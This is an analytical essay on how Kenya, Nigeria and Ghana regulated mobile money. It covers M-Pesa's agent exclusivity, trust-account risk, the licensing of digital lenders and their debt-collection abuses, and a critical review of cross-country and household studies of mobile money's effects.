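For M-Pesa's first seven years, its agents worked under contracts that barred them from serving competitors. The conditions in the 2007 letter did not prohibit these contracts. A rival had to recruit and train its own agents, often in villages where the most suitable shopkeeper already worked for Safaricom. Customers had little reason to join a service with no agent nearby, and the shortage of customers gave shopkeepers little reason to become its agents.

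In July 2014 the Competition Authority of Kenya, acting on a complaint from Airtel, got Safaricom to drop the exclusive terms. (Airtel had taken over Zain's Kenyan business and renamed Zap as Airtel Money.) The August regulations then imposed an industry-wide ban on exclusive contracts for exchanging cash and electronic value. By then, Kenya had 116,196 mobile money agents.

The end of exclusivity helped M-Pesa's rivals only a little, because an agent has to buy a separate stock of electronic value for each service. If fifty customers a day want M-Pesa and two want Airtel Money, the money tied up in Airtel's stock earns the shop very little, so the agent has a good reason not to offer Airtel Money even though the rules now allow it.

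Connecting the accounts themselves took longer. From April 2018 customers could send money directly to an account on another network. In April 2022 the central bank and the phone companies launched a scheme that let customers of one service pay at another's shop tills. The scheme began with tills and left out bill payments and withdrawals at a rival's agents.

Safaricom had little reason to hurry to connect M-Pesa with rival services, as a simple example shows. Suppose that 97 of every 100 users are on M-Pesa and 3 are on a rival, that each has one account, and that everyone is equally likely to want to pay anyone else. Without a connection, M-Pesa customers can reach 97 per cent of users and the rival's customers 3 per cent. A connection lets both groups reach everyone, which adds 97 percentage points for the rival's customers but only 3 for Safaricom's. It also removes the main reason to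 choose M-Pesa over a cheaper service. If agreements are optional, the dominant company therefore has the least to gain from agreeing, even though its consent matters most.

Safaricom had about 97 per cent of Kenya's mobile money subscriptions in late 2023, more than nine years after its agents became free to work for other providers and five years after customers became able to send money between networks. By early 2025 its share had fallen to about 90 per cent, and Airtel had gained nearly all of the difference. Safaricom's dominance can therefore weaken, but it began to do so noticeably only years after the main legal remedies were introduced.

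### Did the letter create the monopoly?

On one reading, the central bank created a dominant company by letting it start early and writing the rules late. M-Pesa had over 5 million customers before Zap had any, so later entrants gained little from a central bank letter on the same terms. A later ban on exclusive agents allowed shops to serve M-Pesa's rivals, but it could not give a rival enough customers to make using those shops worthwhile.

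The other reading is that Safaricom would have won under almost any rules. It was already Kenya's largest phone company, with the best-known brand and a network of shops selling its airtime. People also want the service their relatives use, so an early lead tends to grow.

Several facts favour the second reading. The central bank never gave Safaricom an exclusive right. Zain's earlier service, Sokotele, started in the same year as M-Pesa and still failed. Muthiora counts six mobile money services in Kenya by the end of 2010, two of them independent of any phone company. One of these two, Tangaza Pesa, could send money across all networks, which should have been a strong selling point, but neither it nor any other rival came close to M-Pesa.

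Banks were also slow to catch up. They had been allowed to use agents for several years, but a survey of Kenya's financial outlets, compiled in 2012 and 2013, found 7,052 bank agents and 48,524 mobile money agents.

Tanzania's central bank took a similar approach to Kenya's, using letters of no objection, but several phone companies of comparable size competed there and divided the mobile money market between them. This suggests that Kenya's near-monopoly had more to do with the structure of its phone market than with the central bank's letter.

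Still, Safaricom's share of the phone market does not fully explain its dominance of mobile money. In 2023 it had about two-thirds of Kenya's mobile lines but 97 per cent of mobile money. Network effects are the obvious explanation for the difference, but they depend partly on rules. Customers benefit from being on the biggest network mainly when the networks are closed to each other, and exclusive agents make the biggest network bigger still.

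Tolerance probably did not create Safaricom's dominance, but it failed to limit it. A letter that banned permanent exclusivity and required M-Pesa to connect with later services on fair terms would have been a small burden in February 2007, when the company had no national network to protect. The central bank could also have asked for concessions later, each time Safaricom sought approval for a new service. Officials focused on customers' money, laundering and system failure, and there is little sign that they considered competition.

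A condition that ended agent exclusivity after a few years would have preserved most of Safaricom's incentive to build its network. Safaricom spent heavily on recruiting and training agents, and it might have spent less if a competitor could use them the next day. That could have slowed the launch, which would have hurt people without bank accounts. These concerns support a few years of exclusivity rather than the seven Safaricom got.

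### Could the central bank still have closed M-Pesa?

From 2014 the central bank undoubtedly had the legal power to close M-Pesa, but it is much less certain that it could have used that power. Muthiora estimates that 59 per cent of Kenyan adults were using mobile money in March 2014, with 12.5 million active customers. In a 2013 survey, 66 per cent of respondents called their mobile money accounts very important to their finances. The reassurance that the service was too small to threaten the payment system also no longer held, since mobile money accounted for 6.59 per cent of the value passing through Kenya's payment systems in 2013, up from less than 1 per cent in 2008.

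In a closure, the regulations require the provider to stop all transfers immediately and hand its customer database to the central bank. The central bank takes control of the business, freezes the trust money, announces the closure in at least two newspapers and arranges for customers to get their money back. It can appoint someone else to pay them, including another mobile money company.

This plan is sensible for a small provider, but for M-Pesa it would have required somebody to repay millions of people, many of them far from a bank branch, without the system they normally used to get cash. The other mobile money companies together had only a small fraction of M-Pesa's customers. In practice, the central bank would have had to rely on Safaricom, the company it had just shut down, for the software, staff and agents to make the payments.

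A temporary suspension would not be much easier, because under the regulations it triggers the same steps as a permanent closure, including halting transfers and distributing the trust money. The central bank therefore has no simple way to pause M-Pesa for a week while it investigates a problem.

Shutting M-Pesa would have hurt the public more than Safaricom, while the general fine in the regulations, at most one million shillings, was too small to hurt anyone. The useful powers between these extremes were to stop a company from launching new products or appointing more agents, and to dismiss its officers or trustees. These punish the company while customers keep their service, and the draft Bill's provision on executives would strengthen one of them. By 2014, the central bank could correct how M-Pesa was run but could no longer realistically shut it down.

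### If a bank holding the money failed

The trust protected customers much better against Safaricom's bankruptcy than against the failure of a bank that held their money. The trustee consulted the central bank and then spread the money across several banks, but no law required this until 2014.

The regulations limit each bank to 25 per cent of any pool larger than 100 million shillings. They also require at least two strong banks, but two banks could together hold only half of such a pool. The provider would have to use at least four banks or put the rest into Kenyan government securities, which the regulations also allow.

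If a bank holding a quarter of the pool failed and nobody recovered anything from it, each 100 shillings of electronic value would be backed by only 75. Because the regulations require providers to redeem electronic value at face value, customers who withdrew early would get their full amount. Once three-quarters of the value had been redeemed, there would be no money left for the remaining customers. Anyone who understood this would rush to an agent, and M-Pesa would face the kind of run it had supposedly avoided by not lending.

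The provider must keep the pool whole, but the 2014 capital rule did little to ensure that it could. The cap applies only to pools above 100 million shillings. Just above that size, one bank failure could cost the pool 25 million, yet an issuer needed only 20 million in capital. The 250 million required by the draft Bill would cover the loss of a quarter of any pool up to 1 billion. M-Pesa's pool was probably approaching that size in 2008 and must be far larger now. If it lost a quarter, the loss would far exceed either minimum, and customers would be relying on Safaricom's wealth and willingness to pay, or on a government rescue.

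Government securities avoid the risk of a bank failure but can be slow to sell when many customers want cash at once. Business Daily's *M-Pesa, Airtel Money can invest customer deposits under new Bill* reports that the draft Bill would let providers keep using them alongside bank accounts that pay interest. It also reports growing calls for companies to share the income with customers. Under the 2014 regulations, the income goes to charity or to other uses allowed by trust law. If customers received it, M-Pesa would lose one of the features that the central bank's lawyers relied on in 2007 to distinguish it from a bank.

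## Kenya's phone lenders: the business the permission did not cover

In 2007 the central bank's lawyers cleared M-Pesa partly because nobody would lend out its customers' money. By the end of 2012 Kenyans could borrow through M-Pesa within minutes. Other firms lent their own money, paying it into borrowers' M-Pesa accounts and collecting repayments the same way, while customers' money stayed in the trust account. Officials had not studied lending by outsiders as a risk before they wrote to Safaricom, and many of the lenders had no financial regulator until 2022.

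### A bank's loan and an app's loan

M-Shwari, the first of these products, started in November 2012. According to FSD Kenya's *Digital Credit in Kenya* (2025), early users were drawn by curiosity and the wish to borrow. Customers reach it through the M-Pesa menu, but their accounts are with the Commercial Bank of Africa, which had also held M-Pesa's pool. The bank takes savings, makes loans and uses a customer's record with Safaricom to decide how much to lend. Because the lender was a bank, the central bank could already inspect it and require it to hold capital against bad loans.

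The app lenders came a little later and had no bank behind them. A firm raised money from investors, put its app in an app store and lent to anyone who passed its automatic check. Kenya's Banking Act covered firms that take deposits from the public. A firm that lent only its investors' money took no deposits, so it didn't need a banking licence.

M-Pesa had fallen outside the same Act for the opposite reason, that it took in the public's money but did not lend it. Together, M-Pesa and an app lender gave a customer a place to keep money and a source of credit, which is most of what a bank provides, though neither was a bank. This was less dangerous to savers than it might seem, because their money was never mixed with the money being lent. The danger was to borrowers, and Kenya's banking rules had never been designed mainly to protect them.

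*A Digital Credit Revolution* (Kaffenberger, Totolo and Soursourian, 2019) describes digital credit as instant, automated and remote. An applicant who uses an app first lets it read data on her phone, typically including her contacts and the text receipts that M-Pesa sends after each payment. The app uses this data to estimate what she earns and whether she will repay. The lender then sends the loan to her M-Pesa account, and she repays by sending money to the lender's business number. M-Pesa saves the lender the cost of branches and cashiers, and its receipts give the lender a free record of the applicant's income.

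### What a month's credit costs

Lenders usually quote a fee for the month instead of a yearly interest rate. Daily Nation's *Easy digital loans drive Kenyans into multiple debt* reports that the fee for a one-month loan is usually 6 to 10 per cent, while microfinance institutions charge an average of 30 per cent a year.

M-Shwari charged a fee of 7.5 per cent on a one-month loan, so a trader who borrowed 2,000 shillings would repay 2,150. If she borrowed 2,000 again every month and paid each 150-shilling fee from her earnings, she would pay 1,800 shillings in fees over a year, or 90 per cent of the loan. If she instead borrowed enough each month to cover the old loan and its fee, her debt would grow by 7.5 per cent a month. She would owe about 4,764 shillings at the end of the year, an annual rate of 138 per cent.

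| Monthly fee | Fee on 2,000 shillings | Yearly rate, fees paid monthly | Yearly rate, fees added to the debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 120 | 72% | 101% |
| 7.5% | 150 | 90% | 138% |
| 10% | 200 | 120% | 214% |

The annual rate can be misleading. A trader who borrows 2,000 shillings for a fee of 150, buys vegetables with the money and sells them for 2,600 has made a good bargain, however high the annual rate. That rate fairly describes the cost only when she cannot stop borrowing.

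These fees also leave the lender little room for default. At a fee of 7.5 per cent, a lender that recovers nothing from defaulters loses money once more than about 7 borrowers in 100 fail to pay, even before paying its staff. It cannot sensibly sue over 2,000 shillings. It therefore has a strong incentive to find a cheap way to frighten people into paying.

### Late payers, defaulters and their relatives

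The best early evidence on borrowers comes from a nationally representative phone survey of more than 3,000 Kenyans in 2017. FSD Kenya, a body that promotes access to finance, ran it with CGAP, the national statistics bureau and the central bank, according to CGAP's *Kenya's Digital Credit Revolution Five Years On*. Of those who owned a mobile phone, 35 per cent had borrowed digitally, or 6.1 million people by the Daily Nation's count. Borrowers were more often urban, male and educated than other Kenyans. Most used the loans as working capital or for everyday needs, and many were struggling to repay.

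The Sharp Daily cites earlier surveys in which nearly half of digital borrowers had repaid late at least once and 33 per cent were repaying several loans at once. Late payment is weak evidence of harm, since someone who pays three days late may still be glad to have had the loan. Holding several loans is more worrying, because the borrower may be using one to repay another. But the 2017 survey covered the banks' products as well as the apps, so its results cannot be attributed to unlicensed lenders alone.

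Lenders' own records are better evidence on default than borrowers' memories. CGAP's *It's Time to Slow Digital Credit's Growth in East Africa* draws on lenders' records from neighbouring Tanzania, where 17 per cent of the loans granted in the sample period were in default. CGAP also reports that 85 per cent of the loans still active at the end of the period had gone unpaid for more than 90 days. This share is much higher because one-month loans that are repaid leave the books within weeks, while defaulted loans accumulate. A lender that made 100 loans a month for three years and never recovered 17 of each 100 would end with about 80 per cent of its active loans unpaid for more than 90 days. The 17 per cent default rate is the figure to worry about, and CGAP found the highest rates in the poorest and most rural regions.

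In Kenya an unpaid loan could also put the borrower on a credit bureau's list, which other lenders check. MicroSave, a consultancy, reported in the late 2010s that about 2.7 million Kenyans had received a negative listing within three years, about 400,000 of them over less than 2 US dollars. In April 2020 the central bank barred unregulated lenders from sending names to the bureaus and stopped all lenders from listing people for debts under 1,000 shillings. It had no power over the app lenders, so it acted through the bureaus, which it licensed. The measure spared many people a blacklisting over small debts, but it made it harder for lenders to see what applicants already owed elsewhere.

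Some lenders tried to recover debts by messaging the borrower's phone contacts. Global Voices' *Kenyan money lending apps invade borrowers' privacy to recover debts* (2024) describes a borrower in Nairobi whose relative received a text about a loan of 2,560 shillings from the app Okash. The sender wanted the relative to make the borrower pay that day, "before we proceed and take legal action". The relative had borrowed nothing and had never agreed to share their number with the lender. Global Voices adds that such messages push people to repay the lender before paying for essentials, which is presumably why lenders send them.

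Kenya's data commissioner did enforce the country's 2019 Data Protection Act. In April 2023 the commissioner fined the lender Whitepath 5 million shillings for unsolicited texts to people in users' contact lists, after more than 150 complaints against Whitepath and a second company, according to TechTrendsKE's *Two firms fined Ksh.5 million by ODPC for abusing customers personal data* (2023). That September, The Star (2023) reported a fine of 2.975 million for Mulla Pride, which ran two lending apps, for misusing names and contact details. Mwanaspoti's *Digital lenders risk CBK purge on rising breaches* reports that Whitepath was also one of three lenders told to pay a combined 2.25 million in another round of privacy cases. A lender with hundreds of thousands of customers can afford a fine of 5 million, which equals the 7.5 per cent fees on about 26,000 loans the size of the Okash one.

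### Evidence that the loans helped

The most careful study of M-Shwari, *Fintech and household resilience to shocks* (Suri, Bharadwaj and Jack, 2021), found benefits. It compared people whose credit scores were just high enough for a loan with people who narrowly missed the cut-off. The two groups were otherwise much alike, so any difference between them was probably due to the loans. Households that qualified were 6.3 percentage points less likely to give up some expense after a setback. About a third of those who could borrow did so, and the loans did not replace other credit.

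M-Shwari was the supervised product, so this is limited evidence about the apps. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) is more relevant. It reports a trial in Nigeria in which a digital lender approved some applicants at random, regardless of their credit score. About three months later, these applicants reported greater well-being than those the lender had turned down. The trial ruled out large effects on income and spending in either direction, though three months is too short to detect a slow build-up of debt.

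Customers of Tala, one of Kenya's larger app lenders, were also positive. In a survey reported in The Standard's *How credit is driving quiet revolution in borrowing trends*, 85 per cent of borrowers said they had more self-confidence, though some wanted lower rates and more flexible repayment. This survey is the weakest of the three because it covered only one lender's customers, relied on how they said they felt, and had no comparison group.

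These findings are consistent with the complaints, because an average gain can coexist with serious harm to a minority. The texts to relatives also did not contribute to the loans' usefulness. The evidence supports rules on how lenders price loans and collect debts much more strongly than it supports a ban.

### The licence arrives

The central bank was helping to count digital borrowers by 2017, but it had no power over the app lenders until the Central Bank of Kenya (Amendment) Act of 2021. The Digital Credit Providers Regulations followed in March 2022. Monitoring alone would not have been enough here, because the regulator knew of the problem for years before it had the authority to act.

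The data protection law already applied to the hundreds of digital lenders operating before 2022, but no official could examine their owners and business model and order them to stop lending. Mwanaspoti's *Complaints about digital lenders jump five times* goes too far in stating that no existing law covered them.

The regulations gave existing lenders six months to apply. By the deadline, 288 had applied and the central bank had licensed 10. It told firms that had not applied to "cease and desist", according to Central Banking's *Central Bank of Kenya orders digital credit firms to 'cease and desist'*. The order did not cover the 278 applicants still waiting, who could evidently keep operating. So even the new licensing regime began by tolerating unlicensed lenders, though this time the regulator had their names, addresses and paperwork.

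| Date | Applications since March 2022 | Licences |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 288 | 10 |
| End of 2025 | not stated | 195 |
| July 2026 | over 800 | 252 |
| October 2026 | over 900 | 281 |

More than four years on, fewer than a third of applications had led to a licence. According to the Central Bank of Kenya's *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers* (2026), the bank reviews business models, consumer protection and the fitness of owners and managers, and most of the remaining applicants have yet to submit documents. Officials may be slow because they are careful or because they are short of staff. The published figures do not show which, or how many applicants the bank has refused.

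Licensing did not shrink the business. Licensed lenders had 110.1 billion shillings in outstanding loans at the end of 2025, almost double the 55.2 billion of a year before, according to Capital FM's *CBK* (2026). Part of the rise comes from newly licensed lenders, whose loans were not counted in these statistics before. By August 2026 licensed lenders had issued 9.6 million loans worth 165.1 billion shillings, according to Capital FM's *CBK licenses 29 more digital lenders, taking total to 281* (2026). The average loan was about 17,000 shillings, far more than the sums in the harassment cases, because the total includes business loans and finance for larger purchases.

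### Complaints after licensing

The 2022 regulations bar lenders from threatening borrowers or their contacts, or using obscene language with them. The central bank reports that compliance has improved, but complaints to Kenya's competition authority rose. The authority handled 197 consumer cases about the financial sector in the year to June 2024, up from 100, with the biggest increase coming from digital lenders, according to Mwanaspoti's *Digital lenders named the worst offenders in consumer complaints*. Complaints about digital lenders alone rose from 67 to 355 in the following year.

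Complaints rose too steeply for growth in lending to explain, since the number of active loan accounts rose by only 71 per cent during 2025. But 355 complaints across several million accounts is fewer than one per 10,000, so a small change in how many borrowers know where to complain could change the figure a great deal. *Digital lenders lament overreaching mandate from regulators* (Kajilwa, 2025) describes a market whose regulation is split between the central bank, the competition authority and the data commissioner, and in which most consumers are unsure who handles what. The complaint figures are therefore poor evidence that lenders behaved worse after 2022, though they do rule out any claim that licensing solved the problem.

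Individual cases are better evidence, because they involve firms that had passed the central bank's review. One licensed lender, African Capital, added charges to a loan of 177,720 shillings until the customer owed 500,000. It waived the excess after the competition authority intervened.

A Bill now before Parliament would cap such debts. Once a loan goes bad, a lender could recover no more than the outstanding principal, an equal amount in interest, and the costs of collection, according to Capital FM's report of 2 December 2026, *Kenya*. If the whole 177,720 was principal, African Capital could have claimed 355,440 plus costs under the cap. The cap would do little to lower the price of ordinary one-month loans, because at a fee of 150 shillings a month, a debt of 2,000 takes more than thirteen months to double.

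The central bank also widened its oversight in October 2026 by publishing regulations for all lenders that take no deposits, with a fine of 1 million shillings for paying the annual fee late, according to Business Daily's *Thugge raises compliance fees for non-deposit-taking credit firms*.

### Why the 2007 conditions did not help

The conditions in the 2007 letter applied to Safaricom's operation of M-Pesa. Safaricom broke none of them when a lender texted a borrower's relative, because it had delivered the loan and would deliver the repayment correctly and on time.

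Officials also could not have noticed the problem in Safaricom's monthly returns. A loan of 2,000 shillings passes through M-Pesa as a payment from a business to a customer, much like a wage. The fee, the due date and any threat to the borrower are outside the payment system. The central bank had become fairly good at supervising M-Pesa, but it monitored volumes, idle balances and the trust account, none of which measure debt.

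Safaricom's habit of asking officials before it added a service did not bring the lenders under review either. A lender needs to pay many phones at once and collect from many phones, much as the salary and school-fee services of 2008 already did. The lending apps could build their business from existing functions like these, so officials had no new M-Pesa service to assess. M-Shwari was supervised only because its lender was a bank.

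In 2007, before most Kenyans had a phone that could run an app, the central bank could hardly have foreseen that lenders would text borrowers' relatives. Lending itself was easier to foresee, because M-Pesa had started as a way to repay small loans. Still, requiring officials to approve every business use of M-Pesa would have been a mistake, because it would have overwhelmed a small team with applications from schools, shops and employers, almost all of them harmless.

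Once lending had begun, the central bank could have imposed a narrower condition, requiring Safaricom to report which of its business customers were lenders and how much they paid out, and to serve only those that had registered. Officials would then have had a list of lenders years before the first 288 applied. But Safaricom earned money from M-Shwari, so it would have been policing its own competitors, and some lenders would have described themselves as something else. Still, the central bank used the credit bureaus in this way in 2020, without waiting for Parliament.

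## Nigeria and Ghana: what strict rules cost

Kenya's trouble with phone lenders arose because it let services start before anyone had written rules for them. Nigeria and Ghana wrote rules before their first mobile money services opened, and both barred phone companies from running their own services. Use stayed low for years, and both central banks eventually relaxed the rules.

### Nigeria: 21 licences, few customers

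The Central Bank of Nigeria issued its framework for mobile payments in 2009, two years after M-Pesa's launch, because it wanted a similar success. In 2010, 46.3 per cent of Nigerian adults had no access to basic financial services. A 2012 national strategy aimed to raise access to payment services from 21.6 per cent to 70 per cent by 2020, with mobile payments as one of the main means.

*Regulating Innovation for Financial Inclusion* (Ezechukwu, 2021), a legal study of what went wrong, describes the rules. Only licensed operators could offer mobile payments. Banks, alone or together, and other companies could apply for a license, but phone companies could not. The central bank argued that phone companies had no experience of applying financial rules and would put the whole financial system at risk. Guidelines issued in 2014 kept the ban, limited phone companies to carrying the operators'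 messages, and required them to treat all operators alike in price and traffic. Phone companies could sell airtime but could not let customers use it as money.

The worry was reasonable, but a ban was a harmful way to deal with it. A separate subsidiary that makes no loans would have removed much of the risk, and the central bank adopted that arrangement nine years later.

Nigeria's central bank had issued many licences, 21 by 2014, but many of the licensed companies that were not banks never opened for business because they could not afford the computer systems and the agents. The few that did open had no well-known brand and few agents. Banks added mobile payments to their existing phone services, which presumably appealed most to people who already had a bank account. The ban excluded phone companies, which had well-known brands and many shops. A 2015 survey mapped about 8,533 of their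 outlets across Nigeria.

Nigeria's first service opened in February 2011. Two years later, registered accounts equalled 7.5 per cent of the adult population, but only 0.3 per cent of mobile phone users were active customers (Evans and Pirchio, 2015). In a 2016 survey that Ezechukwu cites, about three-quarters of Nigerians did not know about mobile money, and only 1.3 per cent had ever signed up for it or used it.

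The policy had failed by either registration figure, but the two conflict, since 7.5 per cent of adults cannot have registered by 2013 if only 1.3 per cent had ever done so by 2016. The most likely explanation is that operators count accounts, including duplicates and forgotten ones, while a survey counts people.

The central bank first tried to fix the shortage of agents without lifting the ban. From 2015 a phone company could become a "super-agent", which let it use its shops to serve licensed operators' customers but not hold electronic money itself. It would do the hard daily work of the business without having customers of its own.

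In 2018 Nigeria conceded in a revised national strategy that restrictive policies had kept mobile money from becoming widely used. The central bank then created a new licence for "payment service banks", which may take deposits, make payments and run electronic wallets, but may not lend. A phone company can own one through a subsidiary. In September 2019 the central bank gave approval in principle to three, two of them controlled by phone companies. MTN and Airtel, the country's two largest phone companies, received full licences only in 2022.

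### Ghana: three banks for every service

Ghana's 2008 *Guidelines for Branchless Banking* allowed only bank-led services and required at least three banks to take part in each. A phone company could not apply for a licence on its own or partner exclusively with one bank. The central bank called this the "many to many" model. It hoped that customers of different banks and phone companies could pay one another from the start, which would help mobile money spread faster.

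The rule removed much of the reason to invest. Suppose recruiting agents in one region costs 100,000 cedis and brings in 210,000 cedis of extra income, which three banks share equally. Together they would gain 110,000 cedis, but a bank that paid for the agents alone would receive 70,000 and lose 30,000, so each waits for the others. CGAP's research, which Ezechukwu cites, found that in practice banks had little incentive to spend, while the phone companies made most of the investments and resented having no right to lead.

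Ghana required a mobile money service to find three partner banks before opening, when it had nothing yet to share with them. Kenya had the opposite problem, because it left connections between services optional and the dominant company had little reason to connect quickly. A duty to connect with later rivals, once a service had customers, would have discouraged investment less than Ghana's three-bank rule.

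Ghana's first mobile money service opened in June 2009 and did better than Nigeria's. After five years, registered accounts equalled 35.9 per cent of adults, but many were evidently idle. Evans and Pirchio found that by mid-2014 MTN had over 2 million registered customers, of whom about 1 million, or roughly 6 per cent of adults, were active.

In 2015 Ghana issued new guidelines that let phone companies apply for licences to issue electronic money. The World Bank's Global Findex surveys, in which adults report whether they have a mobile money account, cover years before and after the change.

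| Adults with a mobile money account | Ghana | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 13% | 2% |
| 2017 | 39% | 6% |
| 2021 | 60% | 9% |

Ghana's share tripled within about two years of the new rule. Nigeria, which still barred phone companies from leading a service, gained 4 percentage points between 2014 and 2017, while Ghana gained 26. This contrast is the best evidence from either country that the rule mattered.

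This comparison covers only two countries. Ghana's phone companies were already running services under their own brands in 2014, with banks as partners, so they had agents and customers when the rule changed. Some of the later growth would surely have happened without the change. Nigeria's 2021 figure is also weak evidence about the payment service banks, because the two biggest phone companies had not yet opened theirs.

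### Twenty-two countries

The economists Evans and Pirchio studied whether cases like these form a pattern. The Gates Foundation, which promotes mobile money, paid for the work. They started from the idea that a payment service needs senders, receivers and agents at once, and that each group joins only if the others are there. A service grows explosively if it attracts enough of all three, but otherwise loses its early customers and fades.

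They chose 22 developing countries, 14 of them in Africa, to get about as many successes as failures. They collected what data they could find for each on registered accounts, active users, agents and the value of payments. Where the data allowed, they compared countries at a similar time after mobile money launched. They then sorted the countries by judgement. Mobile money had grown explosively in 8, including Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. It had grown slowly in 3, including Ghana, and failed in 8, including Nigeria, India and South Africa. They left the other 3 undecided.

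Their main finding is that heavy regulation, especially a requirement that banks lead, is "generally fatal". Seven of the eight big successes had light rules, and seven of the eight failures had heavy ones. If light rules had been spread at random among these 16 countries, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 1 per cent of the time.

That calculation overstates the strength of the evidence, because Evans and Pirchio classified the rules themselves, knowing the outcomes. Some of their choices are hard to defend. They rated Uganda's restrictions as minimal, although a provider had to have a partner bank or similar institution. They rated Madagascar's as moderately heavy, although a phone company could put its brand on a service as long as it had an exclusive partner bank. Mobile money succeeded in Uganda and failed in Madagascar. If Madagascar is moved to the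 light group, the chance of so uneven a split rises to about 4 per cent. The study is also inconsistent about the failures. According to one passage, all 8 countries required significant bank involvement, but the study's own table lists Burkina Faso's restrictions as minimal.

Burkina Faso also shows that light rules do not guarantee success. It shares a central bank and a set of electronic money rules with Côte d'Ivoire, and both countries' first services opened in December 2008. Five years later, registered accounts in Côte d'Ivoire equalled 54.7 per cent of adults. In Burkina Faso they had reached 0.7 per cent after two years, and Evans and Pirchio took the lack of later news as a sign of failure. Bank-led rules did not always prevent success either. In Bangladesh a bank's subsidiary, bKash, built a service that worked on most phone networks, and registered accounts equalled 22.8 per cent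 of adults after three years. The Norwegian-owned phone company Telenor got round Pakistan's bank-led rules by buying 51 per cent of a bank, though growth there was slow.

"Heavy regulation" also lumps together rules that had different effects. Evans and Pirchio blame both bank-led rules and strict identity checks, but their own tables give little support for blaming the identity checks. Mobile money failed in Nigeria, Haiti and South Africa, which let customers open small accounts with fewer documents, and succeeded in Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda and Rwanda, which required full registration from everyone. Most of the countries where it failed did limit phone companies.

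### Banks, dominant phone companies and agents

The successful countries differed from the others in more than their rules. The table uses Evans and Pirchio's data. The medians for branches and bank accounts are calculated from their country figures, leaving out countries with no figures.

| | Explosive growth (8 countries) | Slow growth (3) | Failure (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with light rules | 7 | 1 | 1 |
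| Income per head, US dollars | 1,007 | 1,871 | 2,296 |
| Bank branches per 100,000 adults | 5.5 | 8.1 | 9.6 |
| Adults with a bank account | 33% | 27% | 25% |
| Agents per 10,000 adults | 27.6 | 9.5 | 2.7 |

The countries where mobile money succeeded were poorer and had fewer bank branches than those where it failed, so people there had more to gain from a new way to send money. Evans and Pirchio acknowledge that they cannot separate this from the effect of light rules, because a government with few banks to rely on may also be more willing to let a phone company try. But slightly more adults in the successful countries had bank accounts, which is some evidence against the idea that a lack of banking drove adoption. And Nigeria had about as many branches as Kenya, 5.8 per 100,000 adults against 5.5, so the number of branches does little to explain why mobile money failed there.

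A dominant phone company probably speeds up the spread of mobile money but isn't necessary for it. Safaricom had 78 per cent of Kenya's mobile market in 2010, which might also help explain why mobile money succeeded there. In Tanzania, the largest phone company had only 36 per cent of the lines, and mobile money still took off, though more slowly. Mexico's Telcel had 71 per cent, but mobile money failed there.

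The number of agents is harder to interpret. The successes had ten times as many agents per adult as the failures, and across nine countries with data the correlation between active agents and active customers was 0.79. But shopkeepers become agents when there are customers to serve, so having many agents may be a result of success. Strict rules may also do some of their harm by reducing the number of agents, since they keep out the companies with the most shops. In that case, holding the number of agents constant would hide part of the harm. The services also differ in age. Nigeria had 3.65 agents per 10,000 adults after two years, while Kenya had about 2.7 after one.

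M-Pesa also needed more than permission. VoxDev reports that the people who built the service give much of the credit to the pilot and the agent network.

Countries that changed their rules are more informative than a comparison of 22 countries at one point in time. Sri Lanka had bank-led mobile money from 2007, but it did not catch on. In 2011 the central bank allowed companies other than banks to offer it. The phone company Dialog opened a service in June 2012 and had a million registered customers within a year, about a fifth of them active. Evans and Pirchio thought it too early to call this a success, but the sequence was the same as in Ghana.

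Ghana also counts against another of their conclusions, that explosive growth comes "quickly or not at all". In their successful countries, the median time to take-off was 17 months. Ghana's take-off came after more than five years, once the rule had changed, which suggests that a strict rule delays a service more than it prevents it. The harm from a refusal therefore depends on how long it lasts and what people do without in the meantime.

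### What Kenyan households gained

Kenya has the best evidence on that, because researchers followed the same households while M-Pesa spread. *Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs* (Jack and Suri, 2014) examines what happens when a family has a setback, such as an illness or a failed harvest. Most poor families in Kenya have no insurance, so they turn to relatives, who often live far away. The average gift or remittance in the survey travelled more than 200 kilometres. Carrying it by bus cost about 5 dollars one way. An M-Pesa transfer cost about 40 cents, plus 1 to 2 per cent to withdraw the cash.

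Jack and Suri used two rounds of interviews with 2,282 households between late 2008 and 2010, during which the share using M-Pesa rose from 43 to 70 per cent. They compared each household with itself over time to test whether a setback hurt users less than non-users. After a setback, consumption per person fell by about 7 per cent among non-users, with no measurable fall among users. User households that had a setback were also about 13 percentage points more likely to receive money from others, and from a wider circle of people. The effect was clearest among the poorer three-fifths of households.

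M-Pesa users were richer and better educated than non-users, which could explain why they coped better with setbacks. Jack and Suri therefore allowed the effect of a setback to vary with a household's education, wealth and other traits. They also repeated the analysis using how close a household lived to agents instead of whether it used M-Pesa. The number of agents grew fourfold between the surveys, and the growth did not follow the characteristics of the households nearby. In data from before M-Pesa, families in places that later gained many agents had coped no better than families elsewhere.

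Alinaghi (2019), in *Risk sharing and transaction costs*, checked the results by rerunning the original code, writing new code from the article's description, and trying other statistical methods. The findings held up with only minor differences, although some of the original data were unavailable. She could not confirm that the benefit differed between towns and the countryside. The replication makes the original study about as solid as research of this kind gets, but it used the same households, so it cannot correct for problems with the sample, from which about 24 per cent of the original households had dropped out.

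The study measures insurance, which is different from getting richer. If a brother in Nairobi sends 700 shillings to his sick sister, the family as a whole has no more to spend, but it gains because the money matters more to her that month than to him.

### The dispute over 194,000 households

Suri and Jack made a much bolder claim in their 2016 *Science* article, *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*. They estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 Kenyan households, or 2 per cent of the total, out of extreme poverty and moved 185,000 women out of farming and into business or retail work.

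They had surveyed households five times between 2008 and 2014. For the long-run estimate they compared people living in the same small administrative area whose access to agents had grown by different amounts:

outcome in 2014 = a + b × (growth in agents within 1 km, 2008–2010) + effects of the household head's age and gender + an effect for each area

Each extra agent nearby was associated with a fall of 0.7 percentage points in the share of households in extreme poverty, defined as living on less than 1.25 dollars a day. For households headed by women, the fall was 1.5 points. For these households, going from no new agents to six, the gap between the bottom and top quarters of the sample, was associated with a fall of about 9 points. The overall poverty rate was 43.3 per cent. As an explanation, Suri told MIT News that women who used to grow vegetables could now take them to market or open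 a food stall.

Suri and Jack extrapolated the 194,000 by applying the estimate to the average growth in agents and scaling the result up to the whole country. Consumption in 2014 was higher where agents had multiplied, but the average effect on consumption growth since 2008 was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only households headed by women gained on that measure. *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study* advises readers to "handle with care" because the study makes causal claims from observational data.

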